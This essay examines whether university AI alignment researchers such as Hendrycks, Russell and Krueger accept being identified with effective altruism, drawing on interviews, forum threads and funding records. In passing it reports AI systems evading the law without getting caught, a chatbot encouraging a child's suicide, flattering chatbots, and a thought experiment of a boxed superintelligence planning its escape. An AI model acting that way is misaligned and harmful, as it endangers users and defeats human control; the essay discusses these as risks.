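# Whether university alignment researchers accept being identified with effective altruism

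## Effective altruism, the AI safety movement and what it means to be identified with them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money and time. It took shape at Oxford around 2009–2011. In 2009 the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. On 3 December 2011, seventeen people setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism chose the name by vote. The movement's first cause was global poverty. In an AFP explainer that The Standard ran in October 2026, Richard Chappell, a University of Miami professor who supports the movement, said it now has three big causes: global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes the danger from advanced AI.

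Concern about AI connects the movement to university computer science. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend, and effective altruists supplied much of the field's early money and many of its early arguments. Outsiders therefore often count the professors and doctoral students who do this work as effective altruists too, and that label has become a liability. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP article in the Khaleej Times, describes both the damage from the collapse of the cryptocurrency firm FTX in 2022 and the Trump administration's recent attacks.

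### The movement and its neighbours

MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, divides EA into an intellectual project, which uses evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and a practical project, which uses the answers to improve the world. As a working hypothesis, he understands "the good" in terms of wellbeing and counts everyone's wellbeing equally. Two possible worlds containing the same finite set of people are therefore equally good if they differ only in who has which level of wellbeing. MacAskill left out any duty to make sacrifices, partly because 80 per cent of the EA leaders who answered a 2015 survey wanted no such duty in the definition.

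Two further ideas help link effective altruism with AI. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in deciding what to do now; in its strong form, they matter most. Longtermists argue that if people count equally whenever they live, and the future could hold far more people than the present, then even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction saves a huge number of lives in expectation. If a trillion people would live in future (an invented figure), lowering the risk by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation. Many people reject this argument, either because they think people who may never exist have no such claim on us or because they distrust multiplying very small probabilities by very large numbers. They can still worry about AI, since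 a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people alive today.

The rationalist community is closely related to EA but is not a branch of it. It is based online and in the Bay Area, and it formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog posts and LessWrong, the forum that grew out of them. Yudkowsky was already arguing in the 2000s that a superintelligent machine might kill everyone. Rationalists aim to reason better, which for them means holding true beliefs, weighing evidence by probability and catching their own biases, while effective altruists aim to do good. Many people want both, and AFP's explainer describes heavy overlap in membership and ideas. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, was among those who formally endorsed the Centre for Effective Altruism's definition of EA.

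"The AI safety movement" is a looser name that covers researchers, the donors and non-profits that support them, and advocates who want governments or companies to restrain AI. MIRI has moved from research towards advocacy. By its own account, Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000, under another name, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such a system with human values was an unsolved problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem. Its leaders now think the only reasonable course is to stop AI development until someone solves alignment. A professor can publish on alignment for a whole career and disagree with that position.

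### How alignment research reached universities

Oxford was the first university involved, through philosophy. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005 to study very large questions about humanity's prospects. Sandberg's insider history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), is by his own account neither unbiased nor complete. Yudkowsky spoke at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Meanwhile the institute hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Sandberg says institute members began publishing at AI conferences partly because AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in the subject.

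Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote at a conference the institute hosted in 2013. Three years later he launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley with a grant from Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-linked funder of AI safety work (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a notice for the Future of Life Institute, called Russell an "increasingly strong advocate for AI safety research". His co-investigators were Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. All were computer scientists except for one psychologist. CHAI made it possible for students to take up alignment as a doctoral topic in an ordinary computer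 science department, without any involvement with Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

Most academics wrote AI safety off as "very fringe" until quite recently, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Naomi Saphra of Harvard, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared the suspicion of the field to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. She also said the subject is now "super, super hot" among students. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which makes the article's criticism of EA-linked insularity more interesting.

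### Five things "identified with the movement" can mean

In the plainest sense, researchers are identified with effective altruism when they call themselves effective altruists. The movement's own definitions help little here because they describe a person's values and methods, not whether the person uses the name. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's website, anyone who applies its four principles (sensitivity to scale, impartiality, open-minded truth-seeking and attention to trade-offs) in trying to help others "is participating in effective altruism". The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is effective altruism?* includes in the community anyone who cares about the world, makes helping others a large part of their life and uses evidence and reasoning to decide how. A conscientious hospital doctor fits that description and may never have heard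 of the movement, so a person can meet the definition and still truthfully say they don't identify as an effective altruist.

Taking part is more concrete. It includes posting on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, attending the EA Global conferences, or going through a career or training programme. But people take part for many reasons. Krueger used LessWrong in 2023 to tell its readers why some established academics thought them ignorant and overconfident. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who spoke to AFP at EA Global in October 2026, at first found the movement's interest in AI "a little bit off-putting" but has since changed his mind.

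Holding the movement's doctrines is a separate matter, and working on alignment doesn't commit anyone to them. The relevant doctrines are longtermism and impartial maximising, the idea that one should look for whatever does the most good, counting everyone equally. 80,000 Hours, the movement's best-known careers organisation, wrote in its newsletter *Four values at the heart of effective altruism* (2022) that EA "isn't about any particular way of doing good, like AI alignment". Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, likewise told AFP that it would be false to say that EA is AI safety. But MacAskill defines EA as a project and not as a set of moral claims, so even an enthusiastic member need not believe that anyone is obliged to maximise anything. A critic who attacks "EA doctrine" may therefore be describing a view that both the researcher and many effective altruists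 reject.

A researcher can also be tied to the movement by depending on its money or networks for grants, fellowships, references and jobs. Transformer's reporter notes that US federal agencies have little interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations in the field turn to donors worried about advanced AI, who very often have strong ties to EA. An application to Coefficient Giving may therefore reflect conviction, or just a lack of other funders.

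Last, other people can apply the label, as journalists, officials, critics and effective altruists do. *Effective altruism in depth* includes CHAI among the movement's achievements and attributes its founding to "Stuart Russell, and others inspired by effective altruism", wording that seems to apply the label to Russell. CHAI's own description of its mission, to redirect AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", does not mention effective altruism. Outside the universities, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of EA, while AFP's explainer describes his personal and professional circle as entwined with it.

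A researcher can be linked to effective altruism by funding or press coverage without calling herself an effective altruist, taking part in the movement or sharing its beliefs. Ana Reyes, an invented assistant professor, studies how to build AI agents that let people correct them. Coefficient Giving funds two of her five doctoral students, and a newspaper has named her lab in an article on the "effective altruist AI network". These two links may not be independent, because the reporter may have found her name in the funder's grant database. Reyes has never called herself an effective altruist, has no LessWrong account and has attended none of the movement's conferences or programmes. She works on the problem because she thinks badly controlled software will hurt its users, and she believes she owes more to her students and neighbours than to strangers in the far future. A colleague who has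 a government fellowship, runs the campus EA group and has never been noticed by a journalist could differ from her on all five points.

So there is no single test for "accepting" the identification either. Reyes could say without contradiction that she is happy to take the money, that the newspaper has her politics wrong, and that she has no quarrel with effective altruists.

### Who counts as a university alignment researcher

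A university alignment researcher is someone who does alignment research while holding a university post or studying for a doctorate. The boundary of the group is unclear because safety work keeps moving out of universities into companies and non-profits. Sandberg records an example from the neighbouring field of AI governance, in which Allan Dafoe's programme at the Future of Humanity Institute left Oxford in 2021 to escape the Philosophy Faculty's restrictions and became an independent non-profit. The research and many of the people presumably stayed much the same, but the employer changed, and so did the donors the staff had to satisfy.

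People who have left academia should therefore be labelled as former academics. Leaving them out would lose what they said while they were students or professors. Counting them as current academics could make university researchers seem closer to EA than they are, if the people who leave for EA-funded non-profits were already closer to the movement (likely, though it needs checking person by person). The date of each statement also matters, because the same person may have spoken first as a doctoral student and later as the director of a non-profit.

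### What each kind of evidence can and cannot show

A researcher's own statement is the best evidence of what they call themselves, and close to the only evidence. It can go out of date, and since the label now has drawbacks, people have a reason not to answer candidly. Silence is much weaker evidence, because a lab website or mission statement that doesn't mention EA, including CHAI's, is compatible with membership, indifference, or never having considered the matter.

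Comparing what the same person wrote before and after November 2022 can show whether their language changed, but not why. ChatGPT's success brought AI risk a far wider audience in 2023, while the FTX scandal was unfolding, so someone who stopped writing "EA" in that period may have been avoiding the scandal, addressing new readers, or changing their mind.

Interviews and surveys reach people who have never published on the subject. Interviews can bring out people's reasons, but a dozen of them can't establish what share of a field holds a view. Survey results depend heavily on who answers and which answers they can choose. MacAskill cites two surveys of effective altruists that asked whether they saw EA as an opportunity or an obligation. In 2015 respondents could also choose "both"; 42 per cent did, and 21 per cent chose obligation. The 2017 survey dropped "both", and 56.5 per cent of its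 1,843 respondents chose duty or obligation. Some of that increase may be real, but the missing option must account for a good part of it. The 2017 survey was also open to anyone, and MacAskill calls its figures suggestive, not definitive. A poll of alignment researchers advertised on an EA forum would also be self-selected, and would probably overrepresent effective altruists.

Grant records are a good source for dates, sums and the funder's stated reasons, but a poor one for the recipient's beliefs. Open Philanthropy (2016) said it supported CHAI because it wanted to establish AI safety as an academic field, and because Russell was senior, well regarded and focused on the risks that concerned it. His moral philosophy was not among its stated reasons. Grant records also can't show whether the recipient would have done the same work with other funding.

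Shared institutions and vocabulary show how ideas could have spread. Sandberg describes "substantial cross-pollination" between EA and the Future of Humanity Institute. In its 2024 closing statement, quoted by 404 Media, the institute claimed a part in originating the ideas of existential risk, effective altruism, longtermism and AI alignment. A student can therefore pick up the phrase "existential risk" from a machine learning paper and use it for years without having met an effective altruist. Meeting effective altruists is also weak evidence of being one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also took part in the 2013 conference where Russell gave the keynote, and few people would call Dennett an effective altruist for that reason.

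When outsiders call a researcher an effective altruist, the label is evidence about how the public sees the researcher and about the labeller. Effective altruists have a motive to claim a distinguished professor, and opponents of AI regulation have a motive to tie the same professor to an unpopular movement, so their agreement doesn't corroborate the label. Researchers sometimes respond to such labels, and the response can count as their own statement.

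## What Berkeley's alignment researchers have said about effective altruism

CHAI trains doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley, and many of the rationalists and effective altruists who worry about AI live nearby in the Bay Area. Berkeley's alignment students very likely have opinions about them, but few have published one. Dan Hendrycks, who earned his doctorate at Berkeley, has said several times that he is not an effective altruist and has given his reasons. Stuart Russell has explained his fears about AI in many interviews, apparently without ever saying whether he is an effective altruist.

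### Dan Hendrycks and the Bay Area community

Hendrycks left academia after his doctorate in computer science to run the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit he co-founded in 2022. In 2023 he persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to sign a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In a Boston Globe profile that July, *Dan Hendrycks wants to save us from an AI catastrophe* (Scharfenberg, 2023), he partly credited 80,000 Hours, whose careers programme he had gone through, with bringing him to the subject. He also mentioned his evangelical upbringing in Missouri, which had put moral questions at the centre of his life and made him alert to the idea that things could go very badly for humanity.

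He then said that he had never been an EA adherent, though he had had some contact with the movement, and that AI safety can be separate from effective altruism and already is. Both remarks are paraphrased, so "adherent" may be Scharfenberg's word. The denial is consistent with the credit to 80,000 Hours, since careers advice can convince a student that a problem matters without changing the student's other beliefs.

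The second remark is harder to accept if it is about institutions. Scharfenberg pointed out that EA-linked Open Philanthropy was the centre's main funder, and in the same month VentureBeat's *Doomer advisor joins Musk's xAI* introduced the centre by mentioning that funder and its place in a "controversial" movement. If Hendrycks meant that the arguments are separate from effective altruism, he has a good case. In a paper that Scharfenberg summarises, he argues that competition will push companies to hand ever larger decisions to AI systems. One company will tell its system not to break the law, a less careful rival will tell its system not to get caught breaking the law, and the less constrained systems will tend to win. In Observer's *Meet the Researcher Elon Musk Pays $1 a Year to Safeguard A.I*, an October 2025 article about his advisory work for the AI companies xAI and Scale AI, he worried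 about biological weapons, and about cyberattacks on hospitals, airports and power grids that run on software nobody has updated in decades. Neither the argument about competition nor these dangers depend on the value of people who will live in the far future.

In June 2024 Hendrycks again denied belonging to the movement, this time to Bloomberg. A user of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, doubted him because he had gone through the 80,000 Hours programme, feared that AI could end humanity, had started a safety organisation when he could have joined a start-up, and had taken money from two EA-linked funders. This isn't strong evidence that he belongs to the movement. Many people with no ties to it fear AI and act on that fear, and the other two reasons show only that he had contact with the movement and received funding linked to it.

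Hendrycks replied in the thread that he had found the Bay Area EA community on AI risk intellectually dissatisfying since he started his doctorate. He thought its members complained too much for what they contributed, had too much ego for their skill, and deferred to one another so heavily that they had little intellectual diversity. He also objected to a tendency, stronger in the past, to theorise about deep learning systems when experiments should have driven decisions.

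Hendrycks also objected to doctrine. He said he was not a "strong axiological longtermist", meaning someone who holds that far-future effects matter most in ranking outcomes as better or worse. He also said he gave weight to special obligations, which are duties to particular people such as one's own children, and especially to desert, the idea that what people deserve should affect what they get. He thus rejected both the longtermist ranking and the idea that only the ranking of outcomes matters. These objections are separate, because someone could believe that far-future effects settle which outcome is best and still think that a parent may not sacrifice a child to bring that outcome about.

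He added that he hoped AI safety would outgrow EA, and that the Bay Area community had long been "the only game in town on AI risk". The lack of alternatives he describes partly explains how a person could use the movement's careers programme and its funders' money without joining.

One effective altruist replied that Hendrycks was treating a single local, ideologically uniform group as the whole movement. This person wrote that many members elsewhere shared his complaints, and that nobody has to live in the Bay Area, give up special obligations or accept strong longtermism to count as an EA. The reply is right about doctrine by the movement's own account, since MacAskill's definition includes neither longtermism nor a duty to make sacrifices. But Hendrycks had named the Bay Area community in his complaint, and that was the community he would have joined as a Berkeley doctoral student working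 on AI risk. He overgeneralized only in his closing hope, where he wrote "EA" without qualification.

Another commenter defended Hendrycks by arguing that nobody has the authority to decide who is an EA, so it works more like a social identity, which people often refuse because they dislike part of the group. The same commenter guessed that the typical established AI safety researcher gains nothing by publicly identifying as an EA, so a researcher with significant reservations has no reason to do it. If that is right, a bare denial is weak evidence of a researcher's views. Hendrycks's answer is stronger evidence because he gave it to a forum of effective altruists, some of whom had presumably dealt with him for years, and insulted many of them. He had no need to do that if he only wanted to look respectable to journalists. A further commenter, who had also taken EA money and attended EA conferences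 without becoming "an EA", thought the most likely explanation was that Hendrycks meant it.

The thread also turned into an argument about method. Hendrycks had linked a paper to support his remark about armchair reasoning. One critic read it as evidence for the opposite view, that the benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) he and others had built weren't helping much with alignment because they measured things only vaguely related to it. Alignment researchers often have this dispute, and it doesn't depend on either side belonging to the effective altruism movement.

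The user who started the thread then asked Hendrycks whether it would be fair to call him a longtermist of the weaker kind. Hendrycks's answer about strong longtermism does not settle that question. The user also conceded that he had met many scientists who work on AI safety and have nothing to do with EA or longtermism. He wrote that outsiders get the false impression that effective altruists dominate the field because these scientists don't publish open letters and have no billionaire donors.

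### "Suicidal Compassion" and Eigenism

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026) expands the objection about special obligations into an attack on total utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the largest sum of wellbeing (pleasure minus suffering) across all sentient beings. The essay is written in the first person plural, and the EA Forum member who shared it in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* credits it to Hendrycks.

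Utilitarians count wellbeing equally whoever has it, so if AI systems become sentient, their pleasure matters as much as ours. There could also be far more of them than of us, and they might get more pleasure from each watt of power. Someone who wants the largest total should then direct resources to the machines even if people go without, and might have to accept a world without people. Critics of utilitarianism have long made a similar point with an imaginary "utility monster", a being so efficient at turning resources into pleasure that utilitarians would have to give it everything. Bostrom and his fellow philosopher Carl Shulman call such beings "super-beneficiaries" and describe a compromise that would give them 99.99 per cent of resources and leave humans 0.01 per cent. Hendrycks replies that the compromise still shows that utilitarians would favour the super-beneficiaries over humans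 if they had to choose.

Hendrycks does not claim that utilitarians at AI companies want humanity to die out, and he allows that perhaps none of them would endorse it, but he worries about what they would do when faced with hard choices. If voters decided to limit the power of AI systems and keep people in charge, a utilitarian employee who thinks the systems have better values than the voters might see that decision as a serious mistake and release systems capable of taking control. He therefore wants the US government to treat utilitarian influence at AI companies as an insider threat, and to block it once machines can do more of the research.

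In the essay, Hendrycks uses effective altruism to identify the utilitarians. He calls it a "utilitarian-aligned movement" and writes that many of the engineers and philosophers who shape AI systems' values have roots in it. His evidence about Anthropic consists largely of a shared house and two marriages. The forum user had used the same sort of evidence against Hendrycks in 2024, and it is no stronger here. By the standard he applies to others, Hendrycks has roots in the movement too, since he went through 80,000 Hours and ran a centre on Open Philanthropy's money.

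Hendrycks's alternative is Eigenism, which he also develops in a paper. It starts from the puzzle of what self-interest would mean for an AI system, which has no single continuous life to protect because people can copy, pause, branch or merge it. Under Eigenism, an agent multiplies each being's wellbeing (w) by that being's connectedness to the agent (c), then compares options by the sum, Σ c·w. Total utilitarianism is the special case in which every c equals 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mother can give either 10 units of wellbeing to her daughter or 30 to a stranger. A utilitarian would choose the stranger. If her connectedness is 0.5 to her daughter and 0.01 to the stranger, the weighted figures are 5 and 0.3, so under Eigenism she should help her daughter. For alignment, the paper proposes that AI systems and people build up deep shared histories, which would make human flourishing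 part of what an AI system has reason to care about for its own sake.

The weights may not prevent AI systems from replacing humans. If each of 8 billion people has a weight of 0.01, each AI system has a weight of 0.0001, and all have the same wellbeing, then 800 billion AI systems balance the whole of humanity, and any more outweigh it. To avoid this, an Eigenist could cap the combined weight of distant beings. One EA Forum commenter reported that the paper's table gives the family dog about 75 per cent of the weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. If that is right, the theory has something like a cap, but the dog's high relative weight is a consequence of it.

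The only thing Hendrycks rejects by name is a moral theory, and MacAskill would say that effective altruism doesn't include it. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, MacAskill told Mounk that the movement's basic ideas are uncontroversial and that people confuse them with utilitarianism. But he has an interest in keeping the two apart, and impartiality appears both in his own definition of effective altruism, as a working hypothesis, and in the movement's introduction. Eigenism is incompatible with impartiality as a basic moral principle, so Hendrycks has now rejected something that effective altruists officially hold. He has not rejected using evidence to compare ways of helping. The practical difference may be small, since a person could favour family and friends in daily life and still be impartial with the money set aside for charity.

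The member who shared the essay had earlier complained of unfair stereotypes of EAs, and offered this as a fair one. One commenter objected that an AI with the wrong goals would not pursue anyone's wellbeing, including that of other machines, so a utilitarian who hopes for blissful AI still needs someone to solve alignment first. Another thought it odd to portray effective altruists as relaxed about extinction when they seem almost obsessed with preventing it. Hendrycks has a partial answer, because the Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished threats to intelligent life that originated on Earth, which includes AI, from threats to humans specifically. If happy machines replaced us, only the second kind of disaster would have happened. But the distinction makes a practical difference only to someone who expects the machines to be happy, and a utilitarian can doubt that they will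 feel anything.

One commenter objected that Hendrycks mostly assumes impartiality must be wrong because it leads to conclusions that he and most people dislike, and that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. Another asked whether caring more for those closest to us would permit favoring one's own sex or race. Hendrycks reportedly denies that Eigenism supports racism. The slavery comparison seems to me the stronger objection, because it applies to any attempt to refute a theory by appealing to common sense.

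### Stuart Russell's reasons

Russell has made no known public statement on whether he is an effective altruist, but he had early contact with people in and around the movement. Coefficient Giving's *Stuart Russell, Professor of Computer Science and Smith-Zadeh Professor in Engineering* (2014) records a February 2014 conversation in which he discussed risks from superintelligent systems, and his colleagues' attitudes to them, with GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to EA. He was then on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The following year he gave a public lecture there on keeping future AI beneficial. Krakovna's *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (2015) reproduces his summary, in which he promised to argue for "a fundamental reorientation of the field". He was addressing AI researchers who dismissed the danger, and he didn't ask them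 to adopt a theory of ethics.

TIME's 2023 profile traces Stuart Russell's concern about AI to a question that began to preoccupy him about ten years earlier: what if AI researchers succeed? In *Stuart Russell*, a short statement for the Future of Life Institute, he argues that intelligence gives humans power over other species and that we will eventually build systems more intelligent than ourselves, so we have to find a way of "retaining power, forever, over entities that are far more powerful than ourselves". A 2013 email from Human Rights Watch also led him to campaign against autonomous weapons, which he fears someone could produce cheaply and send in swarms to kill people by skin colour or political affiliation.

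"Forever" describes how long the method of control has to work, not how much distant generations matter compared with people alive now, though the word may sound longtermist. Russell's recent interviews are mostly about people alive now. At the Delhi AI summit in February 2026 he said, according to Lrytas' *Ekspertas* (2026), that governments abandon their duty when they let private firms play Russian roulette with every person on Earth. That same week, as Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reported, he compared AI with European nuclear plants, which must keep the risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. He said some AI companies publicly put the risk of extinction from their technology at 10 to 20 per cent, and engineers had told him 60 or 70 per cent. He concluded that the industry was off "by a factor of 10 to 50 million". The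 figures in Mint's report give a factor of 1 to 7 million, and they compare an annual risk with what seems to be a total one, so the exact number isn't reliable, but his argument holds even if the number is far off.

At the probabilities Russell quotes, his argument doesn't need longtermist premises. A 10 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people is 800 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Rejecting longtermism therefore doesn't answer Russell. Critics would do better to challenge the probabilities, which are the opinions of company heads and engineers and which nobody has confirmed by measurement.

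In early 2026, in *‘AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct’*, Sinha asked Russell about his call for a moratorium. Russell replied that if the alternative is human extinction, we should ask what chance of failure we would tolerate, "One in a million, one in a trillion?" At one in a trillion, the expected loss among people now alive is less than a hundredth of one death. Someone counting only those lives would be unlikely to delay a technology that might cure diseases to get the risk that low. Russell would need a further reason for that standard, such as concern for future generations. But his comparison with Russian roulette points to a different reason, that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their agreement. That view doesn't require concern for the far future.

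In September 2026, he also said in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that slowing AI down was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted companies to have to show that a system was safe before they could proceed, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines must. He has more immediate worries too, and told Sinha about a lawsuit over a child whom a chatbot had encouraged to commit suicide. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview from autumn 2026, he worried about chatbots that flatter their users, children who stop thinking for themselves, and AI agents that trade on stolen information.

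Russell also came closest to stating an EA principle in the Estonian interview. He wants machines that are never certain of their goal and that, where they lack knowledge, act in the interest of all humanity and not just of the person using them. That is a kind of impartiality, but he did not say that people should live by it.

The table sets what Hendrycks and Russell have said against the five senses of identification.

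| Sense | Hendrycks | Russell |
|---|---|---|
| Calls himself an effective altruist | Denies it (2023, 2024) | No known statement |
| Takes part | Acknowledges 80,000 Hours; criticises the Bay Area community | Spoke with GiveWell (2014); has not, as far as is known, called such contacts membership |
| Holds its doctrines | Denies strong longtermism (2024) and impartial utilitarianism (2026) | No known statement; his main argument doesn't need longtermism |
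| Depends on its money or networks | Does not contest the funding; says the community was long the only one working on AI risk | No known statement about what the funding implies |
| Others apply the label | Contests it | No known reply to effective altruists who claim him |

### Andrew Critch, Jacob Steinhardt and Anca Dragan

AI Frontiers quotes two estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley. He thinks about 5 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter for survival, and about 10 per cent would accept it because AI will be morally superior and the universe better off without us. Hendrycks cites the second figure as evidence that utilitarian logic is more common among AI leaders. But Critch was estimating the views of AI professionals in general, and a person can think machines will be morally superior without being a utilitarian. The estimates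 are also one man's impression of his colleagues, and they don't show what he thinks of effective altruism or whether the label fits him.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who works on making machine learning systems reliable, published a critique of effective altruism on LessWrong in January 2014, when he was a doctoral student at Stanford. He criticised the movement's habits of reasoning, objecting to overconfident claims that rested on too little background research. Hendrycks made a similar complaint ten years later. Effective altruists often publish this kind of criticism of their own movement, so the critique doesn't show whether Steinhardt considered himself one. He seems not to have said since.

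Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's original co-investigators, appears to have made no public statement at all about effective altruism, longtermism or the rationalists.

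## What researchers at other universities have said

Outside Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin have both written at length about the people who worry most about AI. Krueger shares their fear of extinction but has spent years criticising how they do research. Aaronson kept his distance from them for almost two decades, then announced in 2025 that he was a Rationalist. Neither has plainly said whether he is an effective altruist. Among academics, the two Oxford philosophers who started the movement accept that name most clearly.

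### David Krueger

Krueger taught at Cambridge before he moved to Montreal. In *David Krueger*, a Future of Life Institute profile from his Cambridge years, he said he went into AI because he worried about its effects on society, and about existential risk in particular. He called the problem an ethical priority and wrote that the main goal of his work was to increase "AI existential safety". The phrase may not have been his own choice, since the institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from AI, had asked him why he cared about AI existential safety. He didn't appeal to future generations or to doing the most good. He also doubted that technical research would be decisive, because he saw the arrival of advanced AI as a global coordination problem.

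David Scott Krueger's aim has stayed much the same. According to his staff profile at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, he focuses on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI through research, education, outreach, governance and advocacy. Mila also lists him as a member of CHAI and of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In November 2025 he advertised jobs on LessWrong at Evitable, his new non-profit, and in another post there he wrote that it is obviously the government's job to stop developers from building AI that might kill everyone. If the AI safety movement includes both researchers and advocates, he belongs to it, but none of this makes him an effective altruist.

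In 2026, Krueger told the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons that people were wrong to dismiss talk of human extinction as a publicity stunt by AI companies, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said the concern goes back decades and that he had been in the field for much longer than Anthropic or OpenAI had existed. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were among those who held the concern decades ago, so Krueger was in effect defending their circles, though he named neither man. He thought the heads of the companies were frightened of what they were building and wrongly believed that nobody could stop the race. He proposed controlling the large stocks of computer chips, and the energy, that the companies need. He also attacked people in the industry who want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution, which he called "an incredibly antisocial attitude". Hendrycks blames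 utilitarian reasoning for a similar wish, but Krueger blamed an idea about evolution and didn't mention utilitarians or effective altruists in that answer.

Krueger's complaints about the movement concern its habits. In 2023 he explained on LessWrong why some established academics placed its users at the peak of "mount stupid", the point on a popular graph where a beginner knows least and feels most confident. According to Transformer, the trouble was that people on the forum had long endorsed claims without enough support, such as that AI systems will be "rational agents" or that they might base decisions on what other, imagined AI systems would do. Krueger was describing other academics' contempt, and he continued to use the forum.

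In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) condensed several conversations with safety researchers outside academia into one. He urged them to write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning conferences. They answered that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. He pointed out that strangers might have useful expertise and that machine learning researchers were becoming interested in safety. They granted this but said they didn't know how to write such papers. When he suggested that they learn or hire someone, they said they were too busy and nobody wanted to. He concluded that funders should perhaps pay only for work that outsiders can read and assess. He added a more cynical thought, that a group that doesn't publish protects itself from competition, because newcomers have to come to it for access and more skilled researchers can't easily show that its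 work is poor. In a footnote he said he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives.

In another footnote, Krueger comes closest to saying whether he is an effective altruist himself. He divided AI safety into three communities: academics, people at the companies that build big models, and everyone else, with the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and EA as big components of the last. He was criticising that last group, and as a professor he belonged to the first. But he was sorting people by where they work, and an academic can also be an effective altruist, so the footnote isn't a denial.

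The replies were mostly about publishing. One critic, a full-time alignment researcher who had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment, thought that each researcher could judge whether a paper was worth the time, and that people in computer science departments, such as Krueger and the staff of CHAI, would pass the good ideas on to everyone else. A supporter of Krueger answered that a published paper is a public good. The writer does the work and others get most of the benefit, so writers who consider only their own interests will publish too little. The critic replied that papers also bring grants, jobs and status, which is why academics so often publish too much. But those rewards go mainly to people with academic careers, and Krueger was writing about people who had none. The critic considered this too, but still suspected that the community was putting too much effort into reaching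 outsiders.

The cynical suggestion about competition was less well received. Forum posts are free and easy to find, and one commenter pointed out that journals keep more people out with their paywalls and cryptic style. Another accepted the researchers' explanation that they thought formatting and reviewing weren't worth the trouble, but agreed with Krueger that more of them should publish. About two years later, someone revisiting the post saw significant movement in the direction Krueger wanted.

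In *capybaralet's Shortform*, a collection of notes under his old LessWrong username, Krueger wrote that he was on the site mostly for the alignment content. As an academic, he found the posts hard to skim, so he read fewer of them, and he asked for abstracts and a summary figure near the top. He also advised readers interested in technical safety to learn about AI from conferences and university research groups.

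Krueger has a practical reason to care how the movement looks to outsiders. In *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, an interview from his time at Cambridge, he said he doubted that anyone could solve alignment well enough to make very powerful AI safe. People would therefore have to agree not to build or release some systems, which would take broad support in universities and beyond, not just from the "die hard people" who were already convinced. He thought the existential safety community and the machine learning community each failed to understand the other, and he wanted to repair that. As an example of the gap, he described a classic LessWrong story in which a superintelligent system may answer only one yes-or-no question a day, yet works out the entire outside world from tiny rounding errors in its hardware and plans an escape. Krueger didn't share the intuition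 that this would happen, and wanted researchers to test how much a system could infer from so little.

On the EA Forum, Krueger also criticised the safety community's politics. He thought it had made predictable mistakes by ignoring structural causes of risk, for example by expecting companies to put safety ahead of competition. A structural cause here is a situation in which every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by speeding up, so good intentions at any one company don't help much. He also rejected the argument that the community needn't work on such a problem because others will if it is real. Effective altruists are especially likely to be tempted by that argument because they look for problems that other people neglect. Krueger was objecting to how they had applied their own method, a kind of criticism that members often make.

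### Naomi Saphra and the suspicion of recruiters

Saphra, the Harvard researcher, told Transformer that academics dismissed alignment for so long because they suspected the field as they would a religious recruiter. The researchers whose opinions Krueger passed on instead thought the forum's writers were ignorant. A reader who thinks a writer is ignorant may still check the argument and find it sound, but one who thinks the writer wants to convert them discounts the argument itself, since a missionary would make it whether or not it were true. Better papers would therefore help much less with the suspicion Saphra described than with the belief that the writers are ignorant.

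She was describing how academics in general reacted, and it isn't clear how far she shared their suspicion. She was also talking about people worried about existential risk, and didn't mention effective altruists by name.

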